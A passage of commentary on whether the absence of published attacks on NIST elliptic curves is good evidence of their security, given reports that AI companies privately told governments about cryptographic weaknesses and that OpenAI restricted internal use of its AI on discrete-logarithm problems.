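The argument from scrutiny also depends on people publishing the weaknesses they find. The AI companies instead informed governments, and after several days the public still didn't know what they had found. int08h quotes a report in *The Information* from 30 November that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography, including discrete logarithms. There may be good reasons to delay publication while people replace vulnerable systems, but during such delays the absence of a published attack on the NIST curves is weaker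 evidence that nobody has one. Schneier expects OpenAI's restriction to help for only a few months, until openly available models can do the same work.
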